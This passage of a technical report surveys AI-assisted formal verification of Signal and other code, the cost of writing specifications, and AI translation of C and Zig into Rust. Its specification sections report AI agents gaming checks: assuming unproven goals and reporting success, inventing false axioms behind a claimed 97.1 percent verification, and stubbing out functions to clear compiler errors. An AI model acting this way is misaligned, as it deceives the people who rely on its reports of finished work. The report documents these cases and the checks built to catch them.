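Two parts of the protocol provide these properties. The PQXDH handshake combines conventional cryptography with a method designed to withstand quantum computers. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys. In simplified form, each message key comes from a secret value, and a one-way function H computes the next value from the last, so k₂ = H(k₁), k₃ = H(k₂) and so on. Someone who steals k₃ can't work backwards to k₁, which gives forward secrecy. The thief could still compute k₄, so the two phones regularly mix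 in fresh secrets to restore security after a theft.

Cryptographers had long studied such protocols on paper, but a program can implement a sound protocol badly. If a faulty counter made libsignal use the same key twice, messages could be exposed even though every theorem about the protocol was still true. Chaudhuri and colleagues connected the protocol to its implementation. A human-guided agent wrote the specifications in Lean, and autonomous agents then wrote the proofs about the compiled instructions for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design used in nearly all phones. Lean's checker had to accept each proof against the approved specification.

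Their report includes two kinds of security proof. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption can't be broken without the right key, and rules out mistakes in how the protocol combines encryption operations. A computational proof considers any attacker program with limited computing time and puts an upper limit on its chance of success, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, though DeepMind's announcement of the same day, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), puts the figure at "over three million". The proof rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. That is only one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, but more than five times the length of seL4's abstract specification. The next section covers the cost of reviewing such text.

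At xv6's rate of 8 cents per line, 6.5 million lines would cost about $530,000. But the Lean translation of the xv6 proof was half as long as the Rocq original, so if a line of Lean represents twice as much work, the estimate rises to about $1.1 million. Neither figure includes the cost of the people who guided the specification agent, and both could easily change by a factor of several if the two teams' agents write differently.

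The code was unmodified, unlike that of liblzma, but the proof doesn't cover all of libsignal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that DeepMind compiled a test program that uses the library for one-to-one conversations. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) notes that the proof leaves out group chats, the Android and iOS apps, key generation, and side channels, which are leaks through things like the time an operation takes. The proof also doesn't prevent someone from reading messages on an unlocked phone.

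The proof revealed no new flaws in the parts it covered, whereas OSS-Verify found hundreds across its libraries. One likely reason is that experts had already examined this code closely. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, by the cryptographic verification company Cryspen, describes earlier work with Signal on the post-quantum part of the ratchet. Cryspen had verified its own Rust code for the underlying encryption method, showing among other things that the code is functionally correct and that secret values don't affect its timing. It also helped Signal set up proofs that the new ratchet code never aborts.

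Cryspen's and DeepMind's guarantees overlap, but each covers something the other doesn't. Cryspen dealt with one kind of side channel, which DeepMind left out. DeepMind's proof covers the compiled instructions and the protocol's overall security, while Cryspen worked from source code.

In April 2026, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean's developers announced Signal Shot, a challenge to the community to verify Signal (Bhargavan, *Software Verification in Lean*, 2026). DeepMind published its proof less than seven months later.

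### The processors that people actually use

Signal's proof is for the kind of processor found in phones, but the OSS-Verify proofs are for RISC-V. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most users run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load the C library separately, usually glibc. OSS-Verify instead builds everything into one file with musl, a simpler C library, and its model allows only a single thread. The proofs therefore don't cover the files that most people have installed, but they are still strong evidence about the source code, because most mistakes in C would show up on any processor.

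*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt to close part of this gap. Zellic, a security firm, and its partner V12 started in mid-September 2026 and published a first result on October 30. They built a Lean model of a Linux process on an x86 processor and proved a security property of a program that includes glibc. The proof covers the program from when Linux starts it until it exits, including memory allocation, input and output.

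glibc makes even a trivial program complicated. Before the program's own code starts, glibc typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions on x86 as musl does on RISC-V. It also chooses among several versions of common functions to suit the processor. On the machine that Zellic modelled, the function that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. In musl on RISC-V, it has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. At OSS-Verify's typical 33 lines of proof per instruction, that is roughly 10,000 lines instead of 460 for one small function. At least this cost falls into F, the shared part, and doesn't recur for each new program.

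The result applies only to one particular processor model and assumes that Linux never refuses the program's requests for memory. The program may still crash during glibc's start-up, and the result guarantees a proper ending only for runs that get past that stage. Like OSS-Verify, it covers only single-threaded programs with the C library built in. It shows that such proofs are possible on x86, but not yet that they can be done in bulk.

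### Comparing the three guarantees

| | OSS-Verify | AlphaProof Code | Zellic and V12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code covered | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | A test program that uses libsignal for one-to-one messaging | A program built with glibc |
| Processor | RISC-V | AArch64 | x86, 64-bit |
| Property | Exits normally for every input under 64 MB | Secrecy and authentication of conversations | Every run that gets past start-up ends as specified |
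| Source of the specification | Existing fuzz tests | Human-guided agent | Written for the program |
| Main gaps | Other uses of the library, multiple threads | Group chats, phone apps, side channels, key generation | Other processor models, crashes during start-up, multiple threads |

All three teams proved theorems about machine code. This helps with legacy software because the proofs need only a model of the processor, whatever language the program was written in. A proof about COBOL source code would need a semantics for each dialect. To verify compiled COBOL, someone would still have to model the mainframe processors that much of it runs on.

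Machine-code proofs also cover software that source-level proofs assume is correct. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib that had been verified in Lean. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program depends on. The proof covered only the zlib code. A proof about the program's machine code would have had to account for the overflow, as the cJSON proof has to account for the C library's arithmetic.

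The disadvantage is that the structure of the source code is mostly lost before the program reaches the prover. Lim and colleagues expect that agents will need to recover that structure to find invariants for a whole library, and doubt that Anthropic and Theorem needed to recover it for fuzz harnesses. OSS-Verify's cost per entry point is therefore a reasonable guide to the cost of more entry points of the same kind. A guarantee for every legal use of cJSON would require a definition of legal use and invariants that OSS-Verify's cJSON proof did not need.

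## The cost of deciding what to prove

A proof that cJSON is safe in every legal use can't begin until someone says which uses are legal. Decisions like this hardly affected the budgets of older projects, because proof cost so much more. Writing seL4's specifications took 0.5 person-years, while the refinement proofs took 11. If specification takes S person-years, proof takes P, and AI makes proof k times cheaper, then specification's share of their combined cost is

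> S / (S + P/k)

For seL4, specification made up 4 percent of the combined cost of specification and proof. That share would be 48 percent if proofs were 20 times cheaper, and 82 percent if they were 100 times cheaper. AI can draft specifications too, which lowers these shares, but people still have to decide what the specifications should require.

Lim and colleagues argue that the bottleneck has already moved from working out how to prove things to deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus agree in *The proof is in the spec* (2026), and give the example of a queue that several threads share. Before proving anything about it, somebody must decide whether items have to come out in the order they went in, whether memory allocation can fail, and which operations other threads may interrupt.

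### Old code whose purpose nobody wrote down

With legacy code, there is often nobody left who knows what the program was meant to do, and the code shows only what it does. Suppose a bank's interest program drops fractions of a cent every day instead of rounding once a month. This could be a mistake or a term in the customers' contracts. Either way, other programs may reconcile their accounts against its totals. If the specification requires monthly rounding, the existing code will fail the proof, and changing it to fit could break those other programs, so someone has to ask the people who use the totals.

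For some languages, it is hard even to define what an existing program does. On IBM mainframes, storing 12345 in a binary COBOL field declared with four digits leaves 2345 under one compiler setting and 12345 under another. A formal semantics for COBOL has to cover many such differences. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* quotes the developers of a free COBOL compiler, who warn that a complete compiler for the 1985 standard would reject most existing COBOL code. Every vendor added extensions, and most installations also rely on preprocessors and other systems that the standard doesn't define. There is therefore little incentive to write a semantics for standard COBOL, which would apply to few real programs, or for one vendor's dialect, which would serve only that vendor's customers. COBOL also lacks proof tools. The closest thing to a proof framework covers a subset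 of the language, and nobody seems to have followed it up.

C has the opposite problem. According to Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, researchers have produced dozens of incompatible formal models of C and how it uses memory, so a proof made with one framework is often useless in another. Galois wants a single, extensible semantics for each major language, including the odd behaviours that real systems depend on. One example is seL4's conversion of integers to pointers, which CompCert's theorem doesn't cover.

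### Four kinds of specification

How much people have to decide depends on what they want to prove. The table runs from the least human effort to the most.

| What the proof should show | What people have to supply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The program never crashes | A way to run the code, such as an existing fuzz harness | cJSON's parser |
| The program follows a published standard | A translation of the standard into logic | Linux's zlib code and RFC 1950 |
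| The program behaves like an older one | A semantics for both languages and a definition of "the same" | lf-lean's translated textbook |
| The program does everything its users intend | A decision about every feature and error | seL4's abstract specification |

Crash-freedom costs people almost nothing if a harness exists, but extending it to every legal use of a library takes some work. Even Lim and colleagues' invented library, with three functions, needs five rules:

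- a program may read only while a data source is open;
- only one source may be open at a time, and only an open source may be closed;
- a program may use a source only if it opened successfully;
- it may not use a source after closing it;
- it may not ask for more bytes than its buffer can hold.

Lim and colleagues used AI agents to extract rules about the order of calls from the code and documentation of 29 libraries. One agent wrote a harness, another stated the rules in temporal logic, and a final step checked that the two agreed. The agents found 234 rules, an average of eight per library. The researchers then compared each harness with the library's documentation and didn't have to rewrite any. However, they left out the encryption libraries OpenSSL and Mbed TLS because the harnesses would be too large for people to review properly.

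When software implements a published standard, a committee has already made most of the decisions about what to prove. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026), people wrote and checked a formal version of RFC 8439, the public standard that defines the encryption algorithm ChaCha20. An AI system, CryptoProver, then proved in 15 minutes, for $4.14, that an existing Rust implementation meets that specification. At the salary implied by seL4's accounts, $4.14 pays for about three minutes of an expert's time, so writing the specification must have cost far more than the proof.

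When the goal is to prove a new program equivalent to an older one, the old program serves as the specification, bugs included, so nobody has to work out what the program is for. But people still have to decide which differences count. Two versions of the interest program might produce the same balances but word their error messages differently or write the records in another order. Proving equivalence also requires a formal semantics for the old language, which rules out most COBOL for now. When both languages have a semantics and one definition of "the same" fits everything, as it did for lf-lean, equivalence can take less effort than following a standard.

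Full intended behaviour is the most expensive to specify, because no existing document or program settles what the software should do. The abstract specification for seL4, a kernel with only a few basic functions, took 4,900 lines. Nobody could list all the ways a web browser interacts with people and other systems.

### Defects that proofs don't catch

Verified software can still have defects if its specifications require too little. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, July 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for proof. Its 77,700 lines include encryption algorithms, network protocols and a messaging client. GNATprove, a tool based on automatic solvers, proved all 49,280 logical goals it generated from the code, but the software still had defects.

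One mistake was in FrodoKEM, an encryption method that is designed to withstand quantum computers and comes in several sizes. The agent's code always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. The code passed every proof and the published tests for the smallest size. Only the tests for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

The other defect was in a program that implements SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The agent swapped two of the inputs the program uses to compute its encryption keys. The opening handshake still worked because it doesn't depend on those keys. When the program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the first encrypted message failed.

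The FrodoKEM case is better described as a missing specification, though Philipp calls it a correct proof of a wrong one. For both programs, the agents had proved only the absence of run-time errors such as overflows, so no theorem covered the number of bits or the order of the inputs. They proved functional correctness only for some simpler parts, such as hash functions.

A fuller specification would have caught both defects if it was correct. But an agent that misreads a standard may put the same mistake into the code and the specification, and the proof will then succeed. This is less likely with legacy code, which was written before the specification. If someone misreads the standard when specifying an old library, the proof will usually fail, and people can investigate whether the code or the specification is wrong. This protection disappears if an AI derives the specification from the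 code, because it may turn the code's bugs into requirements.

Experts also make mistakes in specifications. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon Web Services. Ye and colleagues audited the specifications in their Vero benchmark for statements that could be proved false and repaired them.

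A specification can also be worthless because its assumptions contradict each other. Tolmach and Klaus give a mathematical example from a test of AI systems that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. The system received the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. But the system's translation made x a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, including 3ˣ⁺² = 51. Similarly, if no caller can meet a software function's stated conditions, any code will satisfy its specification.

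AI agents sometimes weaken a claim to get a proof accepted. When Philipp's agent couldn't prove some goals, it told GNATprove to assume them and reported success. After Philipp added a rule against this to its instructions, the agent excluded many pieces of code from proof instead. Some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof, so Philipp couldn't ban exclusions entirely, and a person had to keep checking.

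Supervising the agent on FrodoKEM still took only about six hours, whereas a junior developer took about six weeks to produce a similar implementation and proof. That is a 40-fold reduction in human time, or about 20-fold if review and improvements to the agent's instructions are included. Philipp treats this single comparison as illustrative only.

### Letting AI write the specifications

Most specifications in a large proof are internal, meaning they describe helper functions and exist only to break the proof into steps. An AI can write these fairly safely as long as people control the outermost ones. Suppose function f calls function g. If the AI's specification of g leaves out something f relies on, the proof of f will fail, and if g doesn't meet the specification, the proof of g will fail. For this reason, Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to trust most of the specifications in the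 xv6 proof.

Sun and colleagues tested this division of labour on curve25519-dalek, a Rust elliptic-curve cryptography library that Signal uses. People supplied contracts for the library's public functions and a trusted collection of definitions and mathematical facts. CryptoProver wrote the internal specifications and proofs. It finished in 11.4 hours at an API cost of $466.99, without changing any executable code. A machine-checked counterexample showed that one of its internal specifications was false, and the agent corrected it.

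The library's original developers reported that three people needed five months to verify it. Sun and colleagues point out that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 11.4 hours began only after people had supplied the contracts, the trusted collection and the order in which to prove the modules. The researchers also chose a library with an existing proof to compare against, and tuned the system on that library.

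An earlier version of CryptoProver shows why the controls matter. Its task was easier because the specifications were given and only the proofs were missing. After 52 hours and $1,452, the agent reported that 97.1 percent of the library was verified. An audit found that 11 of the proofs rested on axioms the agent had invented, ten of which were false. One stated that any sequence of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. Another five proofs had broken other modules. Yet the model was capable of the work, since in a fresh session it proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45.

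The instructions had forbidden new axioms, but no program enforced the ban. The one rule a program did enforce, against changing the specification under proof, held through all 451 rounds. Sun and colleagues therefore turned the other rules into automatic checks. The final version rejects new axioms, edits to protected files, constructs that skip a proof, and changes that break other modules. Without these checks and the rest of CryptoProver's tools, a run of the same model cost $1,117 and was reported as finished, but the work still contained seven errors. The checks can't show that the human-written contracts specify the right properties, and they cover only the kinds of cheating the researchers thought of.

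Most C code has no contracts to start from. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecAgent*, use AI to write them in four stages:

1. A planning agent reads the program and lists which functions and loops need specifications, what each should express and which depend on others.
2. A second agent writes them, using similar verified examples as a guide.
3. A proof tool called Frama-C checks them against the code. If a proof fails, a repair agent looks for the cause, which may be a weak specification of another function that an earlier step had already accepted.
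4. A critic looks for specifications that pass but say too little, and sends them back.

On 50 programs from 14 real C projects, 96.8 percent of what SpecAgent wrote was correct (precision), and it captured 89.0 percent of the expected behaviour (recall). On a separate set of 811 properties, the proof tool established 604 using SpecAgent's specifications, compared with 523 for the best earlier system. The lower recall matters more for review because a proof tool can reject a false statement but can't detect a missing one. A specification inferred from the interest program would record that the program drops fractions of a cent, but not whether it should.

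Other studies that Tolmach and Klaus summarise give much lower figures. Researchers asked leading models to describe real systems in TLA+, a language for modelling how systems behave. Nearly all the descriptions had correct syntax, but their conformance to the actual code was only around 46 percent. When asked to describe etcd, a distributed database, Claude essentially reproduced the specification from a well-known paper about the underlying method. Another agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean statements, of which Lean accepted 89.5 percent, but only 60.5 percent meant the same as the original. SpecAgent probably does better partly because Frama-C compares each specification with the code, whereas a separate TLA+ model can be consistent and still describe a different program.

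Using another AI as a reviewer doesn't fully solve this. In a study of AI-written specifications for Rust, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. Narrower checks may work better. *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026) combines an agent that builds proof harnesses for C projects with two independent guards. One checks soundness, because a harness that leaves out legal uses can hide bugs. The other checks precision, because a harness that allows illegal uses raises false alarms.

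### How long a person needs to read it all

The proof about Signal's code can be used to estimate the cost of human review. Chaudhuri and colleagues report about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. A reviewer who checks 50 lines per hour against the protocol documents and the processor manual would need 520 hours, or 65 working days. The speed is an assumption, so the table also shows two others. Costs are again based on $139,000 per person-year of 220 days.

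| Lines per hour | Hours | Working days | Cost for one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,300 | 163 | $103,000 |
| 50 | 520 | 65 | $41,000 |
| 200 | 130 | 16 | $10,000 |

The proof checker saves reviewers nearly all the work, because reading the 6.5 million lines of proof at 50 lines per hour would take 74 person-years. The previous section put the cost of generating the proof at $530,000 to $1.1 million. The middle estimate for the cost of review is 4 to 8 percent of that, so review would cost as much as the proof if proofs became 13 to 27 times cheaper. Finding reviewers who know Lean, cryptography and ARM processors may be a harder constraint than the cost.

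According to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026), the project took four weeks. A 520-hour review would have occupied more than three people full time for those four weeks, which is possible for a team of this size. Kohli and Chaudhuri, also quoted by Schneier, say that experts reviewed every specification. Agents then audited the finished proof and marked one percent of the codebase for a person to check again. One percent of 6.5 million lines would be 65,000, more than all the trusted text. One percent of the "over three million" lines in their announcement would be over 30,000, close to the 26,000 lines of trusted text, so the marked part may be much the same as the trusted text.

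The team also tested its specifications, without reading them, by running the system on older versions of Signal with known flaws. The system identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified. This is a cheap test for any legacy program with a record of past bugs, though it can't reveal a gap in the specifications that no known bug exposes.

People need to review a shared processor model only once, as with proofs of shared code. Suppose 16,000 of the 26,000 lines describe the AArch64 processor and the other 10,000 are specific to Signal. For 100 programs with specifications as long as Signal's, people would then have to read about 1 million lines instead of 2.6 million.

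The saving is much greater for crash-freedom, because the only text specific to each program is its harness. With a model of the same size and 50 lines per harness, all 239 entry points in the OSS-Verify collection would need about 28,000 lines of review, little more than Signal alone. At 50 lines per hour, the review would take about 560 hours and cost about $185 per entry point.

Leip adds that using a model of a processor means trusting less text than using a semantics for a programming language. The more projects share a model, the more people have a reason to look for mistakes like the one Kaashoek and Zeldovich found in the RISC-V model. Sharing a model helps much less with behaviour specific to one program. A complete model of IBM's mainframes would show exactly what the interest program does with a fraction of a cent, but the bank would still have to decide whether it wants that.

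## Rewriting legacy code in Rust instead of proving it

Memory safety rules, such as not writing outside a program's own memory, are the same for every program, so the Rust compiler can enforce them without a specification. Other requirements, such as how a bank's interest program should round, have to be decided for each program. AI has made it much cheaper to translate old C code into Rust, but the new program must also do what the old one did, and so far people have mostly checked that with tests, not proofs.

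Wallach's *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* attributes roughly 70 percent of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows to memory errors in C or C++ code.

### What the Rust compiler checks

In C, any number of pointers can lead to the same block of memory, and programmers have to keep track of which part of the program frees it and when. Rust has three rules instead:

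- each value has one owner, and the program frees the value when the owner goes out of use;
- other code can borrow a reference to the value, but no reference may outlast it;
- at any moment, either several references may read the value or a single one may change it.

The compiler rejects programs that break these rules, which prevents them from using memory after freeing it, freeing it twice, or letting two threads change the same data at once without coordination. The compiler often can't know which position in an array a program will access, so Rust checks this while the program runs. If the position is out of range, the program stops with an error called a panic.

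Lim and colleagues' faulty `read` function can run past the end of its data on the second call. A direct translation into safe Rust would keep the mistake but panic at that call instead of leaking the contents of memory. An OSS-Verify theorem rules out the panic as well, but only along the path its harness covers, while Rust's weaker guarantee applies to every path through the program.

Safe Rust doesn't prevent logic errors. A Rust program can still round interest wrongly or pack the wrong number of bits into an encrypted message. Wallach warns that a faulty parser can compromise security even in a safe language, because other code makes decisions based on its output. Panics can also disrupt services. In November 2025, a program at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, panicked when it tried to use a missing value, causing an outage.

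The other gap is the `unsafe` keyword, which permits operations the compiler can't check, such as following a raw C pointer. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) point out in *IDEAS for TRACTOR* that the full guarantee holds only if neither the program nor any library it depends on uses unsafe code. An error in an unsafe block can corrupt data that the safe code relies on.

### Why C is hard to translate

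When a C function takes a pointer to a character, the pointer may lead to a single character, a piece of text or an empty buffer to fill. Its type doesn't show which, or what code should free the memory. Rust has different types for these cases, so a translator has to work out which one applies from the rest of the program. Void pointers are harder to translate, because their type doesn't even show what kind of data they point to. In an example from Arvinte and Cornelius, a data structure has a field declared as `void *hash_table`, and the only clue to what it points to is in a separate function that converts the pointer before using it.

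Shared data can force a redesign. In a doubly linked list, each item's neighbours both point to it, so neither can be its sole owner. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, in the JavaScript interpreter mujs. Its C code keeps pointers to temporary memory in a shared structure, so an error handler can jump out of a calculation and free that memory. The Rust version needs neither the pointers nor the jump, because it frees memory automatically and returns errors as ordinary values, but this change affects every function that uses the structure.

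The tool c2rust avoids these problems by translating C mechanically and keeping its pointers. Wallach shows it turning a three-line greeting program into about 35 lines of mostly unsafe Rust. The result behaves exactly like the original and is no safer.

Exact agreement isn't always desirable. Another of Wallach's examples copies a password into an 8-byte buffer, and a long enough input overwrites the variable that records whether the password was correct. A faithful translation would keep this vulnerability. Google's Gemini model produced a safe version that accepts only the right password. The usual goal is therefore for the Rust program to match the C program wherever the C program's behaviour is defined, and someone has to decide what the Rust program should do elsewhere.

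### DARPA's TRACTOR programme

The largest organised effort is TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA wants automatic translations as good as the work of a skilled Rust developer. The programme's manager, Wallach, said that chatbots' translations were already "often very good, but not always" (DARPA, 2024).

TRACTOR started in June 2025 with six teams, whose methods range from mainly machine learning to mainly programming-language theory. One team, from four universities, received $5 million, according to Barrett-Wilt's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*. It is building formal semantics for both C and Rust so that it can prove its translations correct. Alvin Cheung, one of its leaders, calls this "still a complex and unsolved problem".

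MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the teams' tools with the benchmark described in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026). Each test gives the C and Rust programs the same input and compares their printed output, return codes and changes to files. For a library, it compares the results of function calls. The teams see some of the C programs six months ahead, and the laboratory keeps others hidden. It also measures speed, readability and the number of unsafe operations. Okhravi and colleagues stress that passing these tests does not prove that the two programs are equivalent.

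Counting unsafe operations doesn't show whether the safe code is used. One team produced a safe function and an unsafe wrapper that was supposed to call it, but the wrapper did all the work itself and never called the function.

By September 2026, the laboratory had released two sets of test programs and three larger projects. For the first set, of 150 programs, *ORBIT* (2026) notes that the evaluation report pools the teams' failures, so it can't be used to rank them. The second set has 80 projects of 150 to 3,000 lines each, chosen to include void pointers, manual memory management and similar difficulties. Arvinte and Cornelius report that Intel's tool translated 75 well enough to pass every test. The tool received feedback from expert-written tests as it worked, which may have raised its score, but it completed 73 without feedback.

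### Two translators, step by step

Intel's tool, IDEAS, uses a language model only to write code. Ordinary software decides what to translate and in what order:

1. IDEAS analyses the C program and lists its functions, data structures and global variables, starting with those that others depend on. If several depend on one another, it translates them together.
2. For each item, it gives the model the Rust code written so far and examples of C code that uses the item. It favours examples that involve void pointers.
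3. The model writes a Rust version. A setting in every file makes the compiler reject unsafe code, and IDEAS tries again if the version fails to compile.
4. The model writes a wrapper that other C code can call exactly as before. IDEAS puts the new code and its wrapper into the original program in place of the old C.
5. It tests this mixed program. If a test fails, IDEAS translates the item again. Otherwise, it moves on to the next one.
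6. Once everything is in Rust, IDEAS removes the wrappers, which needed unsafe code.

The mixed C and Rust program lets IDEAS catch a mistake after translating one function instead of thousands. It can test data structures even earlier by converting a C value to Rust and back and checking that the value is unchanged.

Many C libraries have poor tests, so Intel also had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 libraries. These tests covered an average of 88 percent of the branches in the code and cost an average of $13 per library. Translations made using them as feedback were as good as those made with the experts' tests.

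Galois and its partners are taking a different approach, which Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* outlines:

1. CRISP rewrites the C code in small steps, using both AI and symbolic tools, which follow fixed rules.
2. When a language model proposes a change, symbolic analysis guides it and discards unsuitable versions.
3. CRISP repeats this until the result is safe and readable Rust.
4. CLEAR compares the behaviour of the C and Rust programs, including programs with several threads. It relies on a formal semantics of LLVM, an intermediate language to which compilers for both languages can translate.

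Galois describes CLEAR both as a testing tool that compares execution traces and as a tool that formally verifies equivalence. Comparing traces only checks the inputs that were run. To cover every input, CLEAR would need a refinement proof like seL4's, and the cost of the translation should include that proof.

### Tests the translator has never seen

Wang and colleagues measured how reliably passing the available tests indicates a correct translation. Their system, Reboot, translates interpreters (programs that run code written in another language) from C to Rust. It first removes features from the C program one at a time until only a tiny version remains, which for mujs can only print a piece of text. AI agents translate this version and then restore the features one by one in Rust, testing the program after each step.

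Reboot translated six interpreters of 6,000 to 23,000 lines. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours, cost $460 to $1,780 and needed one to 11 human interventions of about five minutes each. All six translations passed every test that Reboot had been given, but only 62 to 92 percent of separate tests that it had not been given. When the researchers put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs before translating it, the memory errors among them disappeared. Most of the translated programs were slower than the originals, typically by 28 to 51 percent.

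Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, found similar problems in other AI translators. For 11 of 34 systems, both the C code and the translated Rust had been released in a form that would run. Hassnain ran both versions on new inputs and counted a difference only where the C program's behaviour was defined. All 11 systems had defects in their released translations. There were 160 in total, of which 93 gave wrong results or crashed on ordinary inputs.

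The mistakes were often simple. One function should compute n(2n − 1), but its translation computes n², so for n = 3 it returns 9 instead of 15. A translation of `tail`, a standard Unix tool that prints the end of a file, printed the last three lines when asked for the last three bytes. Both translations had passed their developers' checks. Those checks accepted 86 defective translations, and for 81 of them had never compared the original and the translation on an input that exposes the defect.

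Formal tools didn't prevent this. A system called VERT used a model checker, which examines every input within set limits. A set-up error kept the comparison from running, so VERT approved 21 of the functions that turned out to be defective. Only one of the 34 systems had reported testing its check on translations known to be wrong.

Hassnain's study did not include IDEAS or Reboot. Fuzzing the original and the Rust version with the same inputs would probably catch many of these defects. Google did this when it used AI to rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images, in Rust. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the Rust version was as fast as the original, but that AI translations still needed human oversight.

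### A plan to translate 100 million lines

In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry propose a non-profit organisation that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of critical open-source code into Rust before 2030. It would cost about $100 million, and they expect it to prevent far more than that in damage. The last column below divides their budget by the number of lines, which gives about $1 per line.

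| Item | Cost over five years | Per line |
|---|---|---|
| 43 staff, with benefits and taxes | $69.9 million | 70 cents |
| Grants to maintainers | $10 million | 10 cents |
| Administration, rent and legal costs | $8.25 million | 8 cents |
| AI use | $5 million | 5 cents |
| Outside security testing and bug bounties | $5 million | 5 cents |
| Total | $98.15 million | 98 cents |

Most of the money would go to people, but there still wouldn't be enough of them to read all the code. Fifteen engineers would validate the translations over five years, a total of 75 person-years. To check 100 million lines in that time, each would have to read about 760 lines per working hour. At the previous section's reading speed of 50 lines per hour, the job would take more than 1,100 person-years. The plan therefore depends on automatic checks, with experts reviewing selected code. Bradley and Sastry acknowledge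 that even extensive tests may not establish that a translation is equivalent to the original.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, gives the best evidence so far about the cost of translating a large codebase into Rust. Its developers wrote it in Zig, which leaves memory management to the programmer, as C does, and they repeatedly had to fix memory leaks and crashes caused by using freed memory. In May 2026, Bun's creator used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, puts the cost at about $165,000 at list price, or 31 cents per line. Anthropic owns Bun and supplied the model, so the team did not pay that price.

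Sumner first spent three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then worked out what should own each piece of data. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time translated the rest, and two other agents reviewed each change with instructions to assume it was wrong. The first complete version had about 16,000 compiler errors, and some agents tried to remove them by replacing functions with empty placeholders. Once the code compiled, the agents fixed failing tests until the whole suite passed on six platforms.

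That test suite made the project possible. Bun's developers had written it in TypeScript, so the tests needed no changes to work on the Rust version. One run makes more than a million checks. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

Sumner thinks that doing the port by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. At the $139,000 per person-year used for seL4, that comes to $417,000, or 78 cents per line. By that estimate, AI cut the cost by about 60 percent and the time by much more. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for rewriting a billion lines, or $1,000 per line, which is more than a thousand times the figure for porting by hand. A direct port by people who know the code is far easier than replacing and certifying an unfamiliar system, but the two estimates are too far apart for both to predict the cost of the same job.

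Bun's token counts also make it possible to compare translation with proof. The formula that estimated the list price of the xv6 proof gives

> p × (5,900 + 0.1 × 72,000 + 5 × 690) = 16,550 × p

for Bun, where p is again the price of a million fresh input tokens. With p at $10, this is $165,500, almost exactly what Sumner reports. The xv6 proof would cost $209,000 at the same price, or $31 per line, which is about 100 times as much as Bun's port. The xv6 team used cheaper models for part of the work, and the central estimate of $104,000 makes the proof about 50 times as expensive per line.

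| Project | Lines | AI cost | AI cost per line | Evidence that the result is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libgit2 (Arvinte and Cornelius) | 112,000 | About $2,500 | 2 cents | One benchmark script and one command, after repairs |
| Six interpreters (Wang and colleagues) | 6,000 to 23,000 each | $460 to $1,780 each | About 8 cents | All given tests, 62 to 92% of unseen tests |
| Bun (Sumner) | 535,496 | $165,000 | 31 cents | Existing test suite |
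| xv6 proof, for comparison | 6,657 | $104,000 to $209,000 | $16 to $31 | Machine-checked proof |

The figure for the interpreters assumes that the smallest one was the cheapest to translate and the largest the most expensive. Arvinte and Cornelius experimented with translating without tests on libgit2, a library for working with the version-control system Git. They had IDEAS translate about 4,600 items at 55 cents each. The result compiled with no unsafe code, but several commands crashed immediately. One crash happened because the Rust code compared the addresses of two pieces of data instead of their contents. Getting the benchmark script and the `git blame` command working took another $6.50 of AI use and eight hours of a developer's time, worth about $630. The total, including that labour, is under 3 cents per line, but it doesn't cover finding any remaining mistakes in the rest of the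 library.

At these prices, the Great Refactor's AI use would cost between $2 million and $31 million, compared with the $5 million budgeted for it. At the low end, there would be almost no evidence that the translations are correct.

Other projects have moved code to Rust with AI. The developers of Ladybird, a new web browser, ported 25,000 lines, about a twentieth the size of Bun's port. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a port that produced 800,000 lines of Rust and that GitHub couldn't have afforded before AI agents.

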